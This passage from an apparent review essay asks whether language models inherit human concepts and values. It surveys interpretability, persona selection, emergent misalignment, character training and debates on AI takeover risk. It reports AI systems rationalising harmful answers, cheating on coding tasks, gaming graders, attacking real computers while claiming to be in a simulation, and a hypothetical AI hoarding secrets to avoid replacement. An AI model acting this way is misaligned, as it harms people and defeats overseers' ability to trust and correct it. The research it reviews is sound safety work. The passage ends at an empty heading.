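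Another experiment separated reasoning about a language from the habit of using it. Researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Native speakers also use their language without thinking about its name.

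The model also resembles people in smaller ways. If someone tells it to ignore a topic, the topic appears in its J-space more often than if nobody had mentioned it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear find themselves thinking of one. J-space also has a limited capacity. About 25 word patterns are active at once, but many belong to the same idea. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six are present at a time across the relevant layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Estimates of human working memory capacity are usually three or four items.

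Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, find the parallels striking, but their paper *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) also lists important differences. Activity in a brain keeps circulating, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once for each piece of text and repeats the process only as it writes more. The model has no body that signals pleasure or pain, and conversations do not change its connections.

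The commentators were not detached observers, since Anthropic invited their commentary and acknowledges in its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that their theory inspired much of the work. But they proposed tests that could have counted against that theory. One examined whether the J-space helps to connect events across a gap, as conscious attention seems to in people and other animals. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting a word from one that came much earlier, but not from the word just before.

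Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a "universal computational solution" for any system that has to chain steps of reasoning together and reuse the results. If so, Claude need not have inherited its workspace from people. Their theory already attributes a workspace to other animals, which don't learn from human writing. The contents of Claude's workspace have a clearer connection to humanity, because they include words that can only have come from people. When the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in its middle layers, and replacing it with "long" changed the Chinese answer to match.

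### Right answers by other routes

A model can use familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model estimated the size of the sum while separately working out its last digit, then combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one. It had learned that explanation, but not the method it actually used, from human writing about arithmetic.

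Other examples involve geometry and counting. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues which found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to do calendar arithmetic. To find the day four days after Friday, a person would more likely count through the names. Models also track the number of characters in each line of text to help predict where the line will break, while people writing by hand can see that they are running out of paper.

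A person could learn any of these methods. Some of the model's steps also come in the order a person would expect. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of its J-space in successively later layers. The model seems to break a calculation into ordinary steps but carry out the individual steps in ways that people do not.

The mismatch between Claude's method and its explanation also has a human parallel. Dehaene and Naccache compare it to choice blindness. In the best-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they had picked the face they had actually rejected. People often have little access to how they reached a decision, so they supply a plausible story.

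This matters in practice because supervisors may rely on such stories. Pierucci and colleagues describe 2026 cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic told Claude models they were in a simulation, although a setup mistake had given them access to real computers. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making this evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic later warned against assuming the model believed what it had written, and found weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

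### Could a model use concepts that people lack?

The methods that find human ideas inside models are designed to look for them. The J-space, for example, contains only patterns linked to single words or parts of words in the model's vocabulary, and it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity. Much of the rest seems to keep track of routine details of grammar and text. Even within the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get lists of words that make no sense to them. They don't know whether these are noise, ideas that need several words, or something real that they fail to recognise.

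Some of what researchers are missing may be alien concepts, which Pierucci and colleagues call xeno-representations. To support this possibility, they count the distinctions a network could make. Any way of sorting its possible internal states into two groups is a possible distinction. A machine with three on-off switches has 2³ = 8 states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which states belong to a group. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and the number of possible groups has 309 digits.

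If a network's states formed a continuum, no language could describe every possible group of them. All finite descriptions fit in one numbered list, and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list could include a description of every group. Actual networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and someone could in principle describe any group by listing its members. For most groups, though, the list would be far too long for anyone to write down, let alone understand.

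Like the argument from the number of possible minds, this counting argument is sound but doesn't establish what training produces, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. A distinction counts as a representation only if it reliably tracks something and affects what the network does next, and nearly all of these groups do neither. The same argument applies to human brains and even pocket calculators, so it can't show that an AI is alien.

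Researchers would need to find an actual example. They might start with a pattern that recurs in many contexts, alter it, and check that this has the same specific effects each time. If every attempt to describe the pattern in words then failed on new cases, it would be a candidate. Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples. In one, they imagine gradually moving a model's activity from its representation of love towards its representation of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Any two lists of numbers have a halfway point, so this one would be interesting only if the model used it for something.

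Convergence between models would not show that they think like people either, because two networks could learn the same distinction even if no person could name it. Groups of agents may provide better evidence. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and then received rewards only for succeeding at a shared task. Their messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to the agents. If developers train agents together in this way, the agents' concepts could depend more on what they need to tell each other than on what people wrote.

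### Uneven abilities

People's abilities tend to go together, so an exam that tests a few skills can predict many others. AI systems don't follow this pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pierucci and colleagues report that about ten thousand agents worked on it together, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, described the problem as "apparently settled" while continuing its formal evaluation. They also cite a study by Needham and colleagues in which models had to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models did better than chance, but even the best did worse than a simple human baseline. These models were older than the ones that worked on Navier–Stokes, so the gap may since have narrowed.

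Pachocki's point that training improves easily measured skills fastest explains part of this, but differences in memory probably explain more. Dehaene and Naccache observe that all the earlier text in a conversation is equally available to a model, whereas people recall the recent past better than the distant past. A model can therefore compare a clause on page 3 of a contract with one on page 300 without turning back. But it forms no lasting memory of the work, so the next day it has no record of the client unless its developers have saved notes for it.

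Models are also weak at working silently. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active patterns in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working. The same model can therefore seem capable or incapable of a task depending on whether it can write out its working, and its score on a test designed for people may not show this. A doctor who passes a licensing examination can almost certainly remember a patient from one visit to the next, but an examiner can't assume this about a model with the same score.

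## Do language models acquire human values from human data?

Training on human writing gives a language model broad knowledge of human values and the ability to play characters who hold them. It is less clear that models also acquire a stable disposition to act on those values. A con man, for example, knows what an honest person would say and can act like one for a while, but he lies as soon as it benefits him.

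Pretraining alone does not train a network to favour honesty. The training text includes both sermons and ransom notes, and a network that predicts it well must be able to continue either. Asking a model about ethics or having it write as a conscientious nurse therefore tests only its knowledge and its ability to play a role. To learn about its disposition, researchers have to observe what it does when acting on a value means giving up something else.

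### Endorsing a rule and following it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built such a test around an imaginary shipping business. A model reads descriptions of five ships and one trade route, then decides which ship to send. It can follow a charter of seven egalitarian rules or pick the cheapest crew.

The researchers first trained one model on invented documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Developers call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. Both models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. In tests where the charter and profit favoured different choices, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit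 model chose profit 92 percent of the time. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

The effect was easy to undo. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. With the original examples, it had kept to the charter even when the researchers made that choice more expensive. With the replacements, it gave up the charter more readily as the cost rose.

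The model's stated opinions hardly changed. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter's clauses and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit.

In another version, every example favoured the charter, but the examples covered only five of the seven clauses. Both models learned those five very well. Training on text about the other two clauses also helped, but much less than training on examples did. The larger model followed those two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not been trained on text about them. For the smaller model, the text raised the figure from 26 to 37 percent.

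The charter was fictional, so it could not have been in the models' pretraining data. Honesty, which appears in a vast number of human documents, may be harder to remove. Baines and colleagues also caution that AI companies probably use different methods from theirs. Even so, the experiment shows that a model's support for a value in conversation is poor evidence of what it will do at work.

### How post-training selects a character

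If a network can write dialogue for both preachers and kidnappers, something has to determine which character answers the user. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author and the AI assistant to one character in the author's stories.

This account starts with pretraining, in which a network has to keep track of what people know and want in order to predict what they will say. Predicting novels, speeches and forum arguments gives it practice at this with a huge range of people and characters, including science-fiction robots.

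A developer can turn such a network into a crude assistant without further training by writing the start of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and letting the network continue it. One early version began with fourteen sample conversations. Post-training then makes some replies more likely and others less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines the network's model of the character they call the Assistant, including its temperament, beliefs and goals. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to the character, even if not to the network.

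This would explain some odd behaviour. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began a sentence about Claude Opus 4 hiding its secret goal and let the model finish it, the model gave the goal as making paperclips. Post-training would not plausibly teach a model this goal, but it is a cliché of stories about dangerous AI.

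*The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds evidence from inside the networks. It recorded the internal activity of three language models as they played 275 roles, including an editor and a jester. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, the Assistant is close to helpful, professional human characters, at one end of a scale that exists before post-training. Pushing a model's activity towards the other end can make it respond as though it were not an AI. Emotional conversations can move the activity the same way without any tampering, so the Assistant character can shift even within a single chat.

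Post-training gives some models the ability to distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models. Base models, which have had only pretraining, cannot do this. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) interprets this ability as recognition of the Assistant's style. On this interpretation, if such a model has a self at all, that self is the character that post-training shaped.

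### When a narrow lesson spreads

The best evidence for persona selection is a failure called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although its new training had mentioned neither.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Each training example works as evidence about the Assistant, roughly according to the rule for updating odds:

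new odds = old odds × P(reply | malicious) ÷ P(reply | decent)

Suppose the network starts with odds of 49 to 1 that the Assistant is decent, and a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a decent one to hide a security hole. One training example in which the Assistant hides a security hole makes the odds about even. A second makes malice about 50 times as likely as decency, and we would expect a malicious character to do other malicious things. Training does not literally perform this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the comparison goes too far.

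The idea predicts a remedy, which is to have the user in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. A decent assistant would also write it on request, so the reply no longer counts as evidence of malice. Models trained on the same code with such requests do not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns from the applause to perform well, not to bully. The idea also accounts for stranger cases, such as a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

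Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model's internal activity before and after the harmful training and found several patterns linked to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" pattern controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour. Marks and colleagues add that the "toxic persona" pattern also responds to quotations from morally questionable people in ordinary text, so the network seems to have learned it from human writing.

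Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that models inherit human characters than that they have alien minds, although the character inherited in this case is a villain. It also shows that the character a model adopts may depend little on the amount of morally good writing in its training data. Both good and villainous characters remain in the model after post-training, and a fairly small amount of new evidence can bring out either.

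Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to other situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. In this method, a model tries out responses and an algorithm strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The researchers report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and say the gains held up when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

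### Is anyone behind the character?

Persona selection could be correct but incomplete. On the Shoggoth hypothesis, the underlying network has its own aims and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues place this hypothesis at one end of a range of views and the "operating system" view at the other.

| View | Where the aims are | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the characters that the network simulates | Anyone who understood the Assistant could predict its conduct, apart from errors |
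| Router | In the characters, and in a simple mechanism that switches between them | Each reply seems to come from a person, but the switching serves a goal that none of the characters has |
| Unfaithful actor | In another human-like character who plays the Assistant | The Assistant's conduct bends towards a recognisable human motive |
| Shoggoth | In the network itself | The Assistant may behave well until it meets a very unfamiliar situation, then pursue aims that people find unintelligible |

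The router is the least familiar of these, but it might be the easiest to create by accident. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth, so a monitor that looked for a dishonest character would find nothing wrong, even though the user would still be misled.

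One way to test these views is to see how a model behaves outside a chat. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a chat, and the model continued the text as part of a computer file. They count this against strong versions of the Shoggoth hypothesis, since one might expect an agent with lasting aims to show them outside a chat too. This is fairly weak evidence, because an agent that can play the Assistant could presumably also play a text predictor.

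In another test, the researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to supply the user's next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. It leaned towards its preferred task in many of the 50 variants, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. Before post-training, the same network typically gave each side about a 50 percent chance.

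A pure simulator of text should have given heads and tails equal probability, so something about the Assistant had affected text that wasn't its own. Defenders of the Shoggoth hypothesis can argue that the network itself has acquired preferences. Defenders of the operating-system view can argue that the Assistant's traits now influence everything the network writes. The test shows that post-trained models are no longer pure predictors, but it doesn't decide between these explanations.

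A harmful plan whose internal causes had no counterpart in the network before post-training would be more telling. So far, researchers have found few new structures of any kind. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1 percent of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. But Marks and colleagues warn that structures learned from scratch may be harder to interpret, which would make researchers more likely to miss them.

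A network can pursue goals without borrowing a human character, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Marks and colleagues think language models are less likely to develop such goals because they already contain many characters, and training tends to reuse what is there, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They accept that this could change as post-training grows, especially if developers train models for work unlike anything people do, such as interpreting industrial sensors.

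The persona selection theory is hard to refute at present. Its proponents count a model's human-like mistakes as evidence for it, but when a model insists that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they suggest that the network is failing to portray its character properly. That explanation may well be right, but it means that only behaviour that is both strange and competent would count clearly against the theory.

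### Preferences, and whose they are

The coin flips also show that a model can have something like a preference of its own, which probably came from post-training. Before post-training, learning what people think of mass poisoning had not by itself made the network's flips lean away from it. This doesn't show that human writing carries no values, since a fair coin should come up heads half the time whatever the author wants.

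A fuller measurement would check whether a model's choices fit together. Researchers can give every option a score, *u*, and assume that

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*u*(B) − *u*(A)))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance of choosing A, and if A's score is 2 higher, the chance is about 88 percent. If one set of scores predicts the model's choices between untested pairs, the model's preferences are consistent. No set of scores would fit a model that picked tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea. Consistency makes a model easier to predict, but it doesn't make its values human or good.

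There is no single set of "human values" for a model to absorb. People disagree about religion, family and the proper role of the state, and some have written more about these subjects than others. Models reproduce common patterns more accurately than rare ones, so they may lean towards the groups that write the most. But developers can override such a lean quite easily, as Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) showed in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to favour America and to prefer six cheeses that are more common there over six European ones. The model rarely chose those cheeses or American companies before the training, but almost always did afterwards.

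The researchers could also teach the model reasons for its values. One version learned from documents that justified all its other rules by their benefit to America, and when the researchers asked about its choices, its answers cited outcomes for America. Another version learned that the rules applied because they were in its constitution, and its answers cited the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues note that the same method could make a model favour any country. A model's explanation of why it holds a value may therefore mostly reflect the material its developers trained it on.

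Developers also have reason to want AIs to have values that few humans hold. Marks and colleagues would like an AI to be comfortable with being switched off or modified, and to work easily with many copies of itself. Few characters in human literature are like that, and many fictional AIs are murderous, so Marks and colleagues recommend writing new stories about admirable AIs and adding them to the training data. An AI trained on these stories would still have learned its values from human writing, but people would have written some of it to make the AI unlike themselves.

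### Does task training wear the character away?

Pachocki worries that training on very hard objectives can teach a well-behaved model to bend its good principles to suit the goal. To test something close to this, Khursheed and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, the two about cheese and America and three more serious ones, which were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The model learned the rules from invented documents, then from sample answers, and finally from rewards for following the constitution.

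The researchers next rewarded the model for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems. It earned no reward for answering such requests in plain words. Without character training, the share of disguised requests to which gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers rose from 8 percent to 82 percent in 60 steps of training. The models with character training had reached only 60 percent by then, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the model without it. When the researchers also kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts, the share of seriously harmful answers still reached 65 percent.

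The character did affect how the models reasoned. The character-trained models produced arguments that their rules did not apply before 92 percent of their harmful answers. One argument was that helping with a shiv, an improvised blade, was acceptable because it was "just a small weapon". Another was that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because nobody would be physically hurt. The original model produced such arguments before only 34 percent of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. The trained models had retained their rules but learned to find exceptions to them, and reminding them of the constitution did not bring their refusals back.

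The character-trained models kept some of their character in behaviour that wasn't rewarded. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, and the character-trained ones learned to cheat too. But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded on how often it used phrases like "grateful", they gamed the grading only about half as often as the original model. Neither kind of training produced the extreme, general malice of emergent misalignment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also kept to some of the limits they had learned in training and broke others.

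This is good evidence that rewards can teach a model motivated reasoning, but it supports only part of Pachocki's claim. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded the forbidden behaviour, whereas Pachocki worries about hard tasks in general. They also used one small model and trained each version of the constitution into it only once.

Ordinary task training seems to have milder effects. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 230,000 documents describing AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, with no safety training. The first copy behaved better on questions close to the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. The task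 training had weakened the documents' influence, yet scores on every conversation test except blackmail improved during that training.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that harmless, unrelated training eroded good behaviour that researchers had instilled earlier. Midtraining made that behaviour last longer, though this result comes from a single run. Baines and colleagues saw something more like Pachocki's worry when they used rewards instead of worked examples in their shipping test. Their model often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, before picking the cheapest crew anyway, even though its training tasks had rewarded both motives equally.

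Training can also change a model's character because that character is bad at the task. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) analyses training in which a computer checks only the final answer. This makes every correct solution more likely, relative to incorrect ones, by the same factor, whatever its style. Suppose a model answers half the time like an accountant, who is right 90 percent of the time, and half the time like a small child, who is right 30 percent of the time. If the factor is ten, the accountant's share rises to about 71 percent, even though nobody graded the style. In the paper's test, a model trained this way was less convincing when it played a kindergartener. Such training could also make a model less kind if unkind reasoning solved more problems, or kinder if it solved fewer.

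Nobody has yet shown that task training caused the rationalising in real incidents. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards which conflict with a model's character may be one reason the Claude model argued that its real targets were simulated. But Anthropic had given the model that idea, so some of the error began with people. The company has given the research organisation METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

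## Does being human-like make an AI safer?

We know from long experience that most people never kill anyone or try to seize power. If AIs resembled us, that experience might reassure us about them too. Hanson thinks they will resemble us enough, and live under similar enough laws, that we have no more reason to fear them than to fear future humans. He thinks people who fear AIs more are "othering" them.

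### The othering charge

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson reviews more than a dozen conversations he recorded about AI risk. He concludes that how partial people feel towards humans over AIs best explains why they disagree. His evidence is that people who feel more partial also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at organising a revolt, and to place less moral value on AIs' experiences. Hanson says these correlations would be puzzling if partiality were not behind them.

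Most of these beliefs about AI have a simpler explanation than partiality. Someone who believes that training can't reliably instil values will expect selfishness, deception and revolt for that reason alone. Partiality better explains why people place a low value on AIs' experiences, since how much an AI's pain matters does not depend on how dangerous the AI is.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith considers the charge that concern about AI risk “others” AIs. As he reconstructs it, the charge fails if AIs are more likely than future humans to turn violent or make the future worthless. Whether AIs are more likely to make the future worthless depends partly on how much future humans' values will change anyway, while the risk of violence depends more on how developers train AIs and what would restrain them.

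Carlsmith adds that some differences justify fear. If Bob enjoys murder and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbours are not bigots for keeping their children away from him.

### Would AIs fit in?

Hanson expects developers to build early AIs that fill roles people fill now and are comfortable for people to deal with. He therefore expects these AIs to share many of our values, habits and styles of thought. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will fit into the economy to the claim that they will have values like ours.

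Employers check only part of a person's character. A firm that hires a bookkeeper checks that she is accurate and punctual. It doesn't check whether she would seriously harm a colleague for her own gain, because it can rely on her upbringing to have taught her not to. An AI bookkeeper has had no upbringing, so its developers have to give it the moral restraint that firms take for granted in people.

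An AI would also learn more about people in some jobs than in others. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects AIs that work in counselling, care or sales to get plenty of training in kindness. AIs in logistics or engineering may get much less, because automatic tests can score most of their work. Davidson suggests that such tests might reward drives to make progress minute by minute and to avoid anything the task does not strictly require. Tasks often do not require consideration for bystanders. Hanson's argument is therefore more convincing for an AI nurse than for an AI that runs a container port.

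### Would the law protect us?

Hanson thinks that law and competition, more than goodwill, are the main forces keeping the peace among people, and also among firms and nations, which he regards as already superintelligent. In an older post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future run by very capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. She would look for low prices, some people she liked, and confidence that nobody would rob her, rather than study a survey of the residents' values. Hanson argues that if robots respected our property, we could live comfortably on our savings, even in a world we found very strange.

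Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people worry too much about robots' values. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so fearing strangers made sense. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between parties with little in common. Each side only has to know what behaviour to expect and be able to translate the other's language. Hanson recommends that humans and AIs live among each other, so that many alliances include both. He also wants the same institutions to settle disputes among AIs and between AIs and people.

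Shared institutions matter because they could give a powerful AI a reason to leave a weak person's property alone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author came partly round to Hanson's view, starts with a simple rule. At first glance, an AI able to take someone's property would do so whenever

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the owner would produce with it

Suppose a field is worth 100 to an AI, and its owner could grow crops worth 5 on it. The AI gains by stealing the field unless theft costs it more than 95. As AIs become more productive, the field becomes worth more to them while the owner's crops are still worth 5, so only a rising cost of theft can protect her. She can't impose that cost herself, but other AIs might if their own property depended on the same courts.

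This is a real reason for hope, but courts have often protected some people's property while denying property rights to others. Slaveholders could sue one another over land while the people they enslaved could own almost nothing. AIs could likewise have strict property law among themselves but exclude humans from its protection. Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes too readily that laws and incentives would still protect people once AIs had most of the hard power.

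Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who have written about how humanity might survive AI, make a similar point about nations. When a critic objected that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another, they answered that states keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the others could do, and that this works only if their power is roughly comparable. Humanity might have no way to deter vastly more powerful AIs.

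People could also lose their legal protection gradually. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover with David Duvenaud* discusses how property rights might erode. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to defend their savings. Hanson points out that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep. He thinks modest savings and secure property rights would spare our descendants that fate, so his reassurance depends on those rights staying secure.

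Hanson also expects that some future organisations run by AI will suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thinks humans as a whole would be fine if each organisation were only a small part of the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply, objects that this describes a world where people have already survived superhuman AI. Hanson answered in the comments that an AI could become dominant only after growing rapidly, so its eventual superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control that growth. Another reader replied that owners had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous and no way to stop training when a model passed a limit. Developers have since begun to test for some dangerous abilities. But Pachocki says they can rely less and less on reading a model's reasoning, which makes Hanson's reliance on watchful owners less reassuring.

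### Would AIs act together?

Many stories of AI takeover assume that AIs would side with each other against humans. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on othering thought Hanson was right to question this assumption and Carlsmith had overlooked the problem. Clever people could in principle join forces and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because their interests differ and they rarely think of themselves as a group. If AIs are like people in this way, it is a mistake to treat even a thousand copies of one model as a single agent. An AI planning a revolt would have to recruit others, any of which might expose the plan. An AI trained to catch deception by other AIs would have no strong reason to join them just because they were AIs.

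Another reader replied that this argument assumes many of the AIs are robustly aligned. If they aren't, people could end up in much the same position whether or not the AIs unite. European empires fought one another for centuries and still took other people's land.

Copies of one model may also cooperate more easily than clever people do, because they share the same training and developers often give them a common task. About ten thousand agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, and more than one agent carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The agents didn't need loyalty to AIs as a class to cooperate in either case.

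Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to show why having many AIs might be safer than having one. Suppose a superintelligent AI has a 50 percent chance of being aligned with human interests. If there is only one, humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving. If there are many, about half of them will be aligned. If they all bargain rather than fight, the aligned half will get about half of the world's resources and humanity will survive. Most people would prefer that to an even chance of either getting all of the resources or going extinct.

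The philosophers list ways the model could fail. The AIs might fight, or misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. Making an AI aligned might also make it less capable, so the aligned AIs would bargain from a weaker position. They conclude that it is hard to say whether one AI or many would be safer.

Another problem is that the model assumes the AIs' flaws are independent. If developers train them all in much the same way, nearly all of them may share the same flaw, and a thousand AIs would protect us little better than one. The coalition argument is therefore more reassuring about AIs from rival developers who use different methods than about copies of a single AI.

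### Four ways an AI could turn out

An AI can be dangerous or harmless whether it resembles people or is very strange. Suppose four AIs each manage a hospital's supplies.

| | Benign | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Has the character of a conscientious pharmacist. It refuses forged orders and hands over its records when the hospital replaces it. | Has the character of a scheming courtier. It craves credit, remembers insults and collects secrets about the doctors so that nobody dares replace it. |
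| Alien | Wants only a high score from the program that grades each day's deliveries. | Wants its stock records to form a certain pattern, in as many records as possible and for ever. It would seize power stations to keep more records. |

The score-seeker has an aim that hardly anyone would have for its own sake, but the hospital can satisfy it by giving up almost nothing. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers should satisfy such an AI's aim as long as they have not caught it behaving dangerously. They would also need to check that doing so did not make the AI less useful or substantially risk making it more ambitious.

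In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith explains that whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how satisfied it is with its best option short of going rogue, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants what power would bring. The courtier and the record-keeper are dangerous because they want things that only power can get them, while the score-seeker already has nearly everything it wants by the end of the day. An AI's resemblance to people matters only if it changes one of these motives.

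Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI would most want would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have strange drives, but doesn't think catastrophe has to follow. People would need to get an AI's values exactly right if they meant to let it run the universe without correction, but he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI only has to turn down opportunities to go rogue in the situations it actually meets.

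He compares this to image recognition, where a program can misread a slightly altered photograph that would fool no human, yet still be reliable enough for everyday use. The comparison makes sense, but AI agents would have to meet a much higher standard. Suppose a company's agents get a million opportunities a year to seize power that isn't theirs, and on average take one in ten million. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is still about 10 percent. Most attempts might fail, but one that succeeded might be impossible to reverse.

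Carlsmith accepts that it is also harder to predict how an AI with alien drives will act in a new situation. An AI that has to make money legally, for example, may look for loopholes when the law gets in its way. A human-like AI might better understand what the rules are for. But people are good at finding excuses, and the character-trained models that called a shiv "just a small weapon" had learned to do the same.

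Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares. Even so, he says that if AIs are smarter than humans and have alien drives, it is extremely dangerous to depend on them to turn down power.

### Humans with unchecked power

Humans have done terrible things when nobody could stop them, so an AI that resembled us might too. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI taking over the world would be less bad than a person using AI to do so.

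Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people can still benefit from both. Developers try to reward only good behaviour in AIs, and they can monitor an AI far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson also expects that someone who seized control of the world would be much worse than the average person, and more likely to have dark-triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). People also hurt one another out of sadism or revenge, motives he thinks an AI with alien values would not have.

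An AI indifferent to people might kill them for their resources, but it would have no reason to keep them alive to watch them suffer. If AIs inherited human motives, they might be less likely to seize power, but the worst of those that did seize it could be far crueller. The character that emergent misalignment brings out is a human villain, which suggests that AIs could inherit such motives.

Davidson acknowledges some problems with his argument. An AI would probably seize power only if its training had failed, so its values might be much worse than those of a typical AI. Nobody knows how much worse, whereas even most human tyrants presumably still value friendship and games. A tyrant who already had everything might also have less reason to mistreat people. Davidson based his favourable view of AI on the friendly assistants of early 2025, and expected later models to be trained more on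 automatically scored tasks and less on being kind.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation than an AI takeover.

Davidson's comparison also shows that obedience is a limited safeguard. An AI that did whatever its owner said would never seize power for itself, but it might help its owner seize power. Some developers might therefore prefer an AI that refuses to help with a coup but does not resist being corrected or switched off.

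### What obedience might miss

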